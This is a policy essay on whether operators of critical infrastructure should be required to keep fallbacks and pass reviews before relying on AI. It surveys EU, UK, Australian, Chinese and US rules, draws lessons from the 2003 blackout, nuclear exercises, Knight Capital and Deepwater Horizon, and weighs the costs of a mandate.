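The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their computer systems generally and deals with dependence on suppliers much better than the NERC standards do.

Say a payment company uses a developer's model, over the internet, to decide which payments to hold as possible fraud. If the model supports a critical or important function, then before signing the contract the company must consider whether it could replace the supplier. It must record the contract in a register, and it must test and approve changes to its systems. It also needs an exit plan, a documented and tested way to leave the supplier without disrupting its own service.

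An exit plan is mainly for an orderly departure, such as when a developer retires a model with six months' notice. Sudden outages come under the company's continuity plans, which it must test at least once a year. The company needs both because a replacement that takes three months to install won't help when a model fails without warning.

The test also has to include the people who do the extra work during an outage. Suppose the company handles 50,000 payments an hour and the AI holds 0.2% of them, or 100, for staff to check. The old rules that take over in an outage hold 2%, or 1,000. If each person can check 20 payments an hour, the company needs 50 people instead of 5. A test that only confirms that the old rules switch on would not show whether the company has enough staff.

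DORA requires the company to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. These deadlines apply even if no attacker was involved. It is less clear what happens if the model stays online but gradually becomes less accurate, because staff may never recognise a single event that they should report.

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that many financial firms share. In November 2025, the supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly builds AI models, although a payment company may use an AI model through one of those clouds.

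Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive requires many operators in energy, water, transport and health to manage risks to their computer systems, plan for continuity and give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. It has no equally detailed requirement for exit plans.

### The UK, Australia and China

These three countries also rely mainly on general resilience law.

| Country | Duty on operators specific to AI in infrastructure | Main general duties | First report of a serious cyber incident |
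|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Operators of essential services must manage risks to their computer systems | 72 hours |
| Australia | None | Many operators need a written risk management programme and a yearly report approved by their board | 12 hours |
| China | No general one | Operators of critical information infrastructure must assess risks every year, write emergency plans and hold drills | 1 hour |

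Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was written to extend its rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. British banks have an additional duty that would suit AI quite well. They must set the longest disruption each important service can tolerate and be able to stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. A water company with the same duty would have to check that its crew could restart a pump before the tank ran dry.

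Australia's risk programmes cover accidents and supplier failures as well as attacks, so they seem a better fit for AI that fails without being attacked. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

China comes closest to requiring a check before purchase. Operators must submit technology for a security review if buying it might affect national security. But the review is about spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign suppliers, so a model that schedules pumps badly could still pass.

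### Voluntary standards

Operators that want to do more than the law requires have plenty of guidance but no complete standard to follow. ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* finds that no single standard yet covers AI risk assessment for operational technology from end to end. (ANSI is the body that coordinates US standards.)

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, available since 2023, and CISA's advice on AI in operational technology are both voluntary. The profile for critical infrastructure that Sheh and Stanley announced is still in development and will also be voluntary. No federal law requires operators to follow any of the three.

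A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Montana apparently meant to cite. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, including its documentation and monitoring, but not whether a particular pump controller is safe. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation, should be more relevant to that question because it deals with AI and functional safety in areas such as industrial control.

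Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. In Montana, the operator must consider a framework when it writes its policy. In the EU, a vendor that follows an officially recognised standard can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Customers can also write a standard into a contract, which may be the quickest way for a water company to make one binding on its vendor.

### Laws for developers

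Recent US laws on the most capable AI models mostly address catastrophes that a developer's model might cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

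An ordinary infrastructure failure could easily fall outside these laws. If a routing error at the developer makes a hospital's AI unavailable for three hours, the developer probably has no critical safety incident to report. Neither law requires the hospital to have a fallback. The hospital may still learn something useful from the published documents, such as which uses the developer advises against.

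On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report that month. Its signatories are AI and technology companies, not the infrastructure operators that depend on them.

### The gaps that remain

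The biggest gap is that none of these laws clearly requires an ordinary power or water company to show, before switching on an AI system, that it makes safe decisions in the company's own network. The EU will require a vendor to test its product, but the vendor may not know the network where it will be used. NERC requires the operator to test changes to its most important systems, but mainly for security.

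Continuity tests are more common, especially in finance, but an operator can often choose a scenario in which the AI keeps working. A water company could rehearse for a flood every year without ever turning off the AI that controls its pumps. Local electricity networks also face fewer requirements than the high-voltage grid, and the smallest US water systems are exempt from the federal requirement to have an emergency plan.

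Near misses involve no outage and usually no attack, so most of the reporting rules don't apply to them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The figure is only a rough guide because the assessment used public information on the most advanced AI and didn't focus on infrastructure.

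## What happened in industries that made plans and reviews compulsory?

The electricity, nuclear power, share trading and offshore oil industries all had rules about plans or reviews before their best-known failures, and the rules were compulsory in all but electricity. None of these failures involved AI, but investigators recorded them in enough detail to show which rules changed what staff did and which only produced documents.

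### Electricity: from voluntary to enforceable rules

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, Canada. Some places waited four days for power, and estimates of the cost in the US range from $4 billion to $10 billion. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began when software stopped working and nobody in the control room realised for over an hour.

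The software that raised alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled shortly after 2:14 pm. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the alarm system had failed, so staff took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. At 2:41 pm the main server failed, and the stalled program moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 pm and thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working, and the alarms were still frozen. Meanwhile, neighbouring grid organisations telephoned about trouble on FirstEnergy's lines. Control-room staff discounted these calls because their own out-of-date information showed nothing wrong.

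Operators had about an hour to act. At 3:05 pm, the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible faults. Then three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, one after another, and just after 4 pm the blackout spread across the region.

NERC, which now sets mandatory standards for the grid, was in 2003 a voluntary body whose members voted on its rules. Regional councils audited power companies, some much more thoroughly than others, but a company that failed an audit didn't have to fix the fault. Many of the rules were too vague to check, including those on running the grid when the control software fails, and NERC hadn't defined any requirements for managing trees. Even so, its investigators found seven violations of its policies, four of them by FirstEnergy. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds the responsible people and organisations accountable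 rather than blaming the alarm processor or the trees.

FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) notes that the causes of the 2003 blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. NERC had no effective way to track whether companies acted on the lessons of past failures.

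Congress provided for enforceable standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first took effect in 2007. The tree standard is a good example of the change. *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013), issued by FERC, the federal energy regulator that oversees NERC, requires companies to inspect every covered line once a year and complete all the tree work they planned for that year. An auditor can check both fairly easily.

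The high-voltage grid seems to have become more reliable. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* reports that transmission outages have become shorter and less severe. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC found measurable improvements in 2025 too.

Winter Storm Fern tested the grid again in January 2026 with days of extreme cold. Robb (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern Lessons*, told Congress that power station outages were far lower than in two earlier storms, Uri and Elliott, and that grid companies never had to cut customers off to protect the system. He gave much of the credit to years of work preparing equipment for winter, which now includes mandatory standards.

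Robb is NERC's chief executive, so he was judging his own organisation's work. He acknowledged that Fern was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand, and he called it a near miss that could have gone very differently in a longer, colder storm. NERC and FERC were still preparing their joint review at the time. Utility Dive also reports that the rate of unplanned power station outages rose to 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% in earlier years, mainly because of coal and gas plants.

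About a million people still lost power during Fern because ice brought down trees and local lines. The high-voltage lines that the tree standard protects did better, but this is weak evidence for the standard, because local lines run much closer to trees and would probably have done worse under any rules. Power companies have also bought better monitoring tools since 2003, and they might have trimmed more trees after such an expensive blackout even if Congress had done nothing. The standard probably helped, because it targets a known cause and auditors can check compliance, but nobody can say how much.

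### Nuclear power: exercises that outsiders grade

The US required emergency plans for nuclear plants long before those plans were adequate. From 1958, anyone who wanted to run a plant had to outline how they would deal with a radiological emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, calls these early plans "vague and sketchy" in its *History of Emergency Preparedness*. Regulators proposed a list of required contents in 1970 and published more detailed guidance in 1977. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 ended without a general evacuation but showed that the requirements were still unsatisfactory.

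Within about a year, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences to plants without a satisfactory emergency plan and gave existing plants until April 1981 to produce one. In the same period, the president put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of emergency planning outside plant sites. The Code of Federal Regulations requires FEMA to judge whether these off-site plans are adequate and whether they "can be implemented", which includes checking training, staffing and equipment.

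The main check is an exercise. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, every plant must practise its plan with the local authorities at least once every two years. The NRC inspects the exercise and FEMA evaluates it. Before a 2017 exercise at Three Mile Island, FEMA said it would send the NRC its evaluation within 90 days for use in licensing decisions. NRC staff also practise their own role in about four full-scale exercises a year. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) gave plants more freedom over their training between exercises but kept the two-yearly exercise.

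As a result, a plant that has run since the early 1980s should have practised its plan about 20 times with outsiders watching. Probably few companies would have paid for that without the rule.

It is much harder to say whether the plans would work. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the industry's trade body, NEI, states that no US plant has had a "general emergency", the most serious class, since the NRC set its criteria after Three Mile Island. Emergency plans can't be credited with that record, because they are used only after something has gone wrong. The exercises also have predictable dates. FEMA announced the week of the 2017 exercise in advance, so it would have measured how well people perform when they're ready, which is probably better than they would perform at 3 am on a holiday.

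GAO also pointed out in the scheme's early years that FEMA had no legal power to make state and local governments take part and could only encourage them. Since 1987, the NRC has assumed that if a local government refuses to help with a plan, the local officials would still do their best in a real emergency. They probably would, but people who have never rehearsed an evacuation may not do it well.

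### Share trading: a rule that didn't prevent the failure

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, details the firm's collapse in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the part of it that counted completed trades without retesting the rest, so the function would no longer stop once an order was complete. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.

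On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which turned them into millions of orders. These produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. If the loss built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

Several safeguards looked adequate and weren't:

- Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but the trading programme it was written for didn't start until 1 August. The stages therefore apparently tested very little.
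- An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- One account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing automatically stopped trading when the account exceeded it.
- Staff tried a rollback by removing the new code from the seven good servers. This made things worse, because it let incoming orders turn on the old function there too.

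A rule meant to prevent this was already in force. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits, and to review these controls regularly. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

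Knight carried out reviews, but the first mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only confirm that it existed. A senior person from the business being reviewed had to approve the reviewers' work. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting error and that he believed Knight complied.

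Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it never asked whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

The SEC announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). It said a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have averted the disaster. But the rule didn't require a second person to check new code. It required controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, which was broad enough for the SEC to punish Knight afterwards but gave the firm's staff little idea of what to check beforehand. The rule may still have prevented failures at other brokers, which nobody would have heard about.

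In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, a stricter set of rules for exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms. They must test their systems, keep backups in a different area, and plan to resume trading by the next business day and critical services within two hours. They must also test their recovery plans with important members at least once a year. This is closer to the nuclear approach, because outside firms take part in the test and would see a failure. But the rules don't cover ordinary brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

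### Oil: an approved plan with walruses in it

Companies that drill in US waters must have a plan for responding to oil spills. The federal government approved BP's June 2009 plan, which covered all its operations in the Gulf of Mexico. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the campaign group PEER reviewed the plan. Its *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* points out that the plan listed sea lions, seals, sea otters and walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live there. The plan also had no information on how to deal with a blowout in deep water.

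The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that wants stronger regulation, adds that BP had no plan for oil reaching the coast or for the failure of the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal a well in an emergency. These gaps were much more serious than the inclusion of walruses, which is nevertheless better evidence that the plan was approved without a careful reading. Judging a blowout plan takes expertise, but almost anyone who read the list carefully would have questioned it.

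The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven people, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Oil then flowed for 87 days and about 4.9 million barrels escaped, or about 56,000 a day, according to Wikipedia's *Deepwater Horizon oil spill*. BP had claimed in its plan that it could remove nearly 500,000 barrels a day, but by the government's estimate, skimming boats recovered only about 3% of the oil.

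In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke had already called such plans "fantasy documents", meaning plans for disasters that nobody really knows how to control, which mainly serve to persuade the public and regulators that somebody does. The people who write them may believe every word. They can go wrong by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one, for example by assuming that methods for small spills in calm water will also work for an enormous spill at sea.

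A fantasy document can be worse than having no plan, because it helps a company get permission to do something dangerous. A plan can be bad without being a fantasy document. The water company whose crew needed 100 minutes to save a tank that lasted 90 had a bad plan, but one timed drill would have exposed the problem. If the company files that plan with a regulator and nobody ever times the crew, the plan becomes close to a fantasy document.

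At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Ed Markey said that the plans of four other large oil companies were about 90% identical to BP's, and that three of them also mentioned walruses.

The agency that approved BP's plan, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's income from drilling and enforced the safety rules. The Department of the Interior replaced the agency, and from October 2011 a separate bureau enforced the safety rules. Regulators also began requiring companies to show that they could get equipment to cap a deep-water well, and in 2012 they had the industry practise lowering a cap to the seabed. The Gulf hasn't had another spill as large as BP's, but such spills are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the changes worked.

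### What separates plans that work from plans that only exist?

The table compares five sets of arrangements on four features that might explain the difference.

| Arrangement | Exercises graded by outsiders | Independent inspection | Penalties | Learning from near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, before the 2003 blackout | Apparently not required | Weak: audits by an industry body | None | Weak: nobody tracked past lessons effectively |
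| Grid, today | Partly: companies run tests and auditors check the records | Yes, with federal oversight | More than $1 million a day | Better: joint reviews after major storms |
| Nuclear plants, since 1980 | Yes, at least every two years | Yes, by two agencies | A plant's licence can depend on its plan | Some: new restart checks after a hurricane in 1992 |
| Knight, 2012 | None that the SEC describes | Reviews by its own staff | $12 million, afterwards | Weak: it fixed only the exact fault |
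| BP, before the 2010 spill | Drills required, but the gaps remained | Weak: approval despite obvious errors | None for the plan's errors, apparently | Unclear |

Graded exercises seem the most promising, although most of the evidence is about how they work rather than what they achieve. Someone who doesn't know how to disconnect a system can still write "staff will disconnect the system" in a plan, but can't do it in front of an examiner. The exercise also has to include the right disaster. Federal rules required drills of spill plans before 2010, but a drill for a modest spill wouldn't reveal that a company had no plan for a deep-water blowout. Clarke counted the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, as a fantasy document despite the NRC's requirements. The local government thought evacuation was impossible and refused to take part. Exercises can also do harm. A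 recovery test cost Knight $7.5 million.

Inspection helps only if the inspectors are independent and check more than the written plan. The body that regulated nuclear power until 1975 was also responsible for promoting it. In 2003, NERC depended on the companies it audited, and BP's regulator collected drilling revenue for the government. Governments later restructured oversight in all three industries to make inspectors more independent. But even an independent inspector who only read plans could not have known that FirstEnergy's staff couldn't tell when their alarms had failed.

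Penalties matter most when the damage falls on other people. Knight's failure cost it $460 million, so the $12 million penalty increased the cost by only 2.6%. In the review-time model used earlier, increasing the operator's loss by that much would lengthen the best review by about a day and a half. Knight already had a reason to be careful, but it didn't know it was in danger, and a bigger fine wouldn't have changed that. By contrast, most of the cost of a blackout falls on the public, so a large penalty can make a power company count losses it would otherwise ignore.

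Failure to learn from near misses is the clearest pattern in these cases, though hindsight probably exaggerates it. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and so had Knight's controls. The SEC made a more specific and useful criticism, that Knight responded to its near miss only by preventing an exact repeat. Knight fixed the test data problem with a checklist item, but asking which other systems could send bad orders might have led it to the controls its order system lacked.

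The cases also suggest a fifth feature, that somebody can check whether a company has met the rule. A requirement to "complete 100% of the year's tree work" is easy to check, unlike one for "reasonably designed controls". But a precise rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of. It is probably best to combine a few precise duties, such as having a second person check every release, with an exercise that can reveal problems nobody listed.

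Four industries are too few to prove any of this, and all four became examples because something went badly wrong. But if a company must demonstrate its plan to someone who can withhold permission, it at least has to find out whether it can carry out the plan.

### Where AI differs

Annual inspections suit trees, and an exercise every two years suits a nuclear plant whose equipment and staff change slowly, but AI can change much faster. If a vendor updates an AI model every month, there will be about 24 versions between one exercise and the next, and the exercise will have tested only one of them. A single faulty release caused Knight's losses. A rule for AI would therefore have to require checks when a system changes as well as on fixed dates. No regulator could watch every update, but an operator could record who checked each one, and an inspector could examine a sample of the records.

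AI models are also harder to inspect. A tree inspector can measure the gap between a branch and a wire, and the SEC could trace Knight's loss to a counter that engineers had moved seven years earlier. If a learned model makes a dangerous decision, investigators may never find an equally clear cause. That makes near misses harder to learn from, because an operator that doesn't know why the model failed can't tell which other situations would make it fail. The operator might retrain the model only on the case it saw, a fix much like Knight's checklist item.

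An advantage of graded exercises is that an examiner can run them without understanding the model. The examiner can switch the model off and time how long staff take to restore the service, or give it a false sensor reading and see whether anyone notices. These exercises test the staff and the fallback better than they test the model.

The nuclear approach is less complete when companies share a supplier. A nuclear exercise usually involves one plant and the authorities around it. Water companies that share an AI product could each pass such an exercise by borrowing engineers from a neighbour, but in a real outage the neighbour would need those engineers itself. An exercise would have to switch off the AI at several companies at once, at least on paper, and include the supplier. The companies might also share a consultant who writes their plans. The oil companies' nearly identical documents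 suggest this can happen.

When several companies use the same product, inspectors who find a dangerous fault at one can warn the others, and one thorough test can serve them all. But the inspectors would need a list of who uses the product, and authority over the vendor as well as the operator. NERC can fine a power company for a badly tested update, but it generally can't fine the vendor that wrote it.

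## Should contingency plans and review be compulsory for AI in infrastructure?

Many people who distrust new AI rules still want operators to be able to run a service without AI. They mostly disagree about whether the law should require operators to plan for this, and whether it should also make them wait for a review before switching on an AI system.

### Who pays for a failure?

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned about externalities in cyber security, according to The Record. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody outside a transaction. If an AI empties a water company's tanks, the company pays for repairs and perhaps a fine, but restaurants that must close and patients whose operations are cancelled bear their own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same argument about AI,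 and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) expresses this as a formula for security breaches involving AI. If a breach has probability p and costs the firm L, the expected cost to society is (1 + e)·p·L, where e is the loss to outsiders for each dollar the firm loses. In the review-time model's example, the operator bore $40m of a $400m loss and outsiders bore the other $360m, so e was 9. A firm that ignores e may deploy more AI than is best for society.

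Governments could instead rely on fines or liability and let operators decide how to be careful. That could work for an operator that knows its risks, but Knight Capital didn't know it was in danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are also lacking, so nobody can say how large e is for a pump controller.

### Careful firms with careless rivals

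A telephone company that tests its AI for three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Requiring both to test removes that disadvantage. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies resist costly safety measures unless the rules seem fair and apply consistently to their competitors. The UK government used a similar argument for regulating data centres. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's cost-benefit assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), predicts "a level playing field".

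This argument is much weaker for a water company, which has no rival. But a common rule could still help the company deal with vendors, because a vendor that can refuse to show its test results to one small customer can't easily refuse every water company in the country.

A common rule can also protect big companies from small ones, because a big company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

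### Dependence that no operator can see

If ten water companies share an AI supplier, they can all lose their AI on the same day, and none could detect this risk from its own records. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls a related problem "coordination failure", where firms would all be better off acting together but each acts alone, and a failure at one can disrupt the others.

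A supplier can also withdraw a model for legal reasons. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British users got no warning. US lawmakers have since proposed several laws that would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous models. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that organisations could be disrupted overnight if the models they rely on were shut down.

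Somebody has to be able to run the pumps when a supplier fails, even if regulators know who uses what and can oversee the supplier. A sceptic could argue that regulators need only a list of who uses what, which doesn't require a plan from every operator. The UK bill would take a fairly light approach to the problem by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers" and bring them under the rules. A badly designed mandate could even increase dependence on suppliers. If regulators approve only two pump-scheduling products, every company will buy one of the two.

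### The coordination gap

Mengesha's paper is mainly about AI developers' safety policies, which he thinks focus on preventing harm but neglect what happens when prevention fails. He includes infrastructure operators among the organisations that would have to respond together.

He argues that they underinvest in preparing for this because the costs fall on whoever prepares, while the benefits are spread widely. For example, if a water company pays for spare pumps that it can lend to its neighbours, the neighbours benefit whether or not they contribute, so each company would prefer somebody else to buy them. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a written trigger limits what managers can do later. A rule to switch off the AI if a tank falls below 60% is awkward for a manager who would rather keep saving electricity.

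Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

His remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators and government agencies would file plans for each. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps. Suppose six water companies each plan to hire tankers from the same firm, which owns four. Each plan looks fine alone, but anybody who reads all six can see that there are too few tankers to go round.

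Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for example with eligibility for government contracts, and making organisations post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. But he thinks transparency without a legal commitment might be enough to improve coordination substantially. His minimum version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. He makes a good case that preparedness is underfunded, but doesn't claim that only compulsion can fix it.

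A water company gets much of the benefit of its own fallback, because it loses less money and trust when its AI fails. The argument for compulsion is therefore stronger for spare pumps, joint exercises and shared warnings than for a map of the company's own valves.

Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios could be the wrong ones, industry or officials could bend the process to their own interests, and organisations could file detailed plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. BP's oil spill plan is an extreme example of the last problem. A registry of untested plans could also make everyone overconfident.

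### Planning before the emergency

Mengesha points out that in fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic response, governments assign responsibilities before a crisis. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* similarly argues that states should define the triggers and limits of emergency powers over AI in advance, though its reason is that governors could abuse those powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited emergency powers only after governors had used them.

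Travis Rosiek, who is also wary of heavy regulation, writes in SC Media that organisations should rehearse realistic AI failures before "a real-world crisis forces a chaotic response". He works for Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

All three are probably right that planning has to come first, but companies might do it without a law. The UK has some evidence on how well advice works. In a 2025 survey, 72% of businesses called cyber security a high priority, but only 49% had done anything in the past year to identify their risks. Only 12% knew about the government's main guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concludes that voluntary measures aren't enough. The survey covers businesses of all kinds, though, and power companies are probably better prepared than most.

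### Delay can cause harm too

If an AI would prevent power cuts, a long review also delays that benefit. *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports a version of this argument from a June 2026 panel. Panellists discussed AI models that find security holes. An operator could use these models to fix its own systems before an attacker got in. A new executive order required a 30-day government review before developers could share such models with trusted partners. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said America's adversaries would have the technology "in months" whatever the US did.

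The panel had mixed views on review. Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, thought 30 days was too short to prepare defences against everything the models would find. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast wanted a public and transparent process for deciding who gets access, because he feared that private decisions could leave out organisations that infrastructure depends on.

The argument also depends on what the AI does. A tool that looks for security holes in a copy of the company's software can't empty a tank, so there is little reason to delay it for months. There is more reason to delay an AI that opens valves, but the company can still get some of the benefit early by letting it make suggestions while the review continues.

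### Do existing rules already cover this?

The UK regulates AI sector by sector, and according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government has so far rejected a single cyber regulator. This approach makes sense partly because a water regulator already knows what an empty main does to water quality, which a new AI regulator would have to learn. In September 2026 the government also rejected a proposed power to shut down AI in an emergency. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) said that companies "have a clear responsibility to develop their products safely" and pointed to the bill as a way to protect essential services.

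Critics see gaps between the sectors. Lord Birt, who proposed the single regulator, calls the bill too narrow because it covers only 12 sectors. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes the US rules for AI in power, transport, finance and health care as a "fragmented mix" with no unified way to authorise a system. This description supports the paper's own proposal, a certificate to fill the gap.

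The gaps within sectors seem more important, especially the lack of any clear duty to test a service with its AI off. Existing regulators could close that gap by adding one sentence to their current rules, requiring at least one test a year to begin with the AI failing.

### Checklists, small companies and regulators

Rosiek argues that "rigid, bureaucratic checklists become obsolete before the ink dries" and that operators should have flexible goals instead. This is a fair criticism of a rule that lists approved software versions. It applies much less to a rule that requires operators to restore the water supply within 60 minutes without the AI, which would still make sense in 2036. The UK bill also gives ministers powers to update the requirements without a new Act.

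The cost to small companies is harder to deal with. Garg told the panel that many organisations lack the people to run advanced models, check what they find and fix the problems, and Jay Harmon, a consultant, said that small and rural telephone companies faced particular risks. Organisations short of staff would have the same difficulty with a thorough review. If compliance costs $0.5m, that is 50 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but $100 per customer for one with 5,000.

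Exempting small companies would leave a gap where it might matter most. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that small companies are more likely to depend on the same models. The UK's current cyber rules exempt small businesses, but the bill would let regulators include one if it is a critical supplier. Twenty small water companies that use the same product could also share the cost of one joint review and test the product separately only where their pipes differ. Each company would still have to do its own drill, because the joint review wouldn't show whether its valves had rusted.

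Regulators may also be short of skills. Out-Law's *Economic impact and regulatory limits in spotlight as MPs debate* reports that some MPs debating the UK bill asked whether bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office would have the capacity and technical ability to supervise so many more companies. The bill would let regulators recover more of their costs from the companies they regulate, but extra money won't quickly produce experienced AI engineers. This is a serious objection to rules that require officials to judge a model, but a weaker one to graded drills, which don't require that.

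### The right to compute

Supporters of a "right to compute" think using a computer for lawful purposes is a fundamental freedom, and that a government should have to prove it needs a restriction before imposing one. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who introduced Montana's law, said in remarks quoted by MultiState that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering" and making things "unfair to business".

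Courts would very probably accept that keeping drinking water safe is a compelling reason. The government would also have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricted computing no more than necessary. That would be harder to show for a rule that bans a water company from using AI until an official approves it. But a rule requiring the company to be able to run its pumps by hand hardly restricts its use of computers. Even people who accept the right to compute could therefore support compulsory fallbacks, and Montana's legislators kept a weak duty to write a risk policy.

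### When would a mandate pay for itself?

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how bad a failure would be. It breaks even when:

loss from a failure = (cost of compliance + months of delay × benefit lost per month) / reduction in the chance of failure

Suppose compliance costs $0.5m and cuts the chance of a failure by 0.5 percentage points. With no delay, the rule is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $100m ($0.5m / 0.005). If the rule also delays the AI by three months, and the AI would have provided $2m of benefit a month, the total cost is $6.5m and the threshold rises to $1.3bn. These numbers are invented, so the table shows results for other values.

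| Change | Threshold without a delay | Threshold with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $1.3bn |
| Compliance costs twice as much | $200m | $1.4bn |
| The AI's benefit is $1m a month | $100m | $700m |
| The delay is one month | Not applicable | $500m |
| The chance of failure falls by 1 point | $50m | $650m |
| The chance of failure falls by 0.1 points | $500m | $6.5bn |

People who argue about paperwork may be focusing on the wrong cost. If there is a long delay, compliance makes up only a thirteenth of the total cost, and the length of the delay and the reduction in risk matter much more.

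The calculation should count losses and benefits to the whole public, so the threshold is lower if part of the $2m a month is business won from a rival. It is also lower if one review reduces the risk for several years. If the chance of failure falls by 0.5 percentage points in each of five years and the cost doesn't recur, the threshold with a delay is about $260m. But an AI that is updated every month may not stay safer for long without further checks, which would add to the cost.

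A mandate also applies to companies that were already careful. Suppose half of operators already do everything the rule requires, and the rule adds only $0.1m of paperwork for them. The average cost falls to $0.3m and the average reduction in risk to 0.25 points, so the threshold without a delay rises from $100m to $120m.

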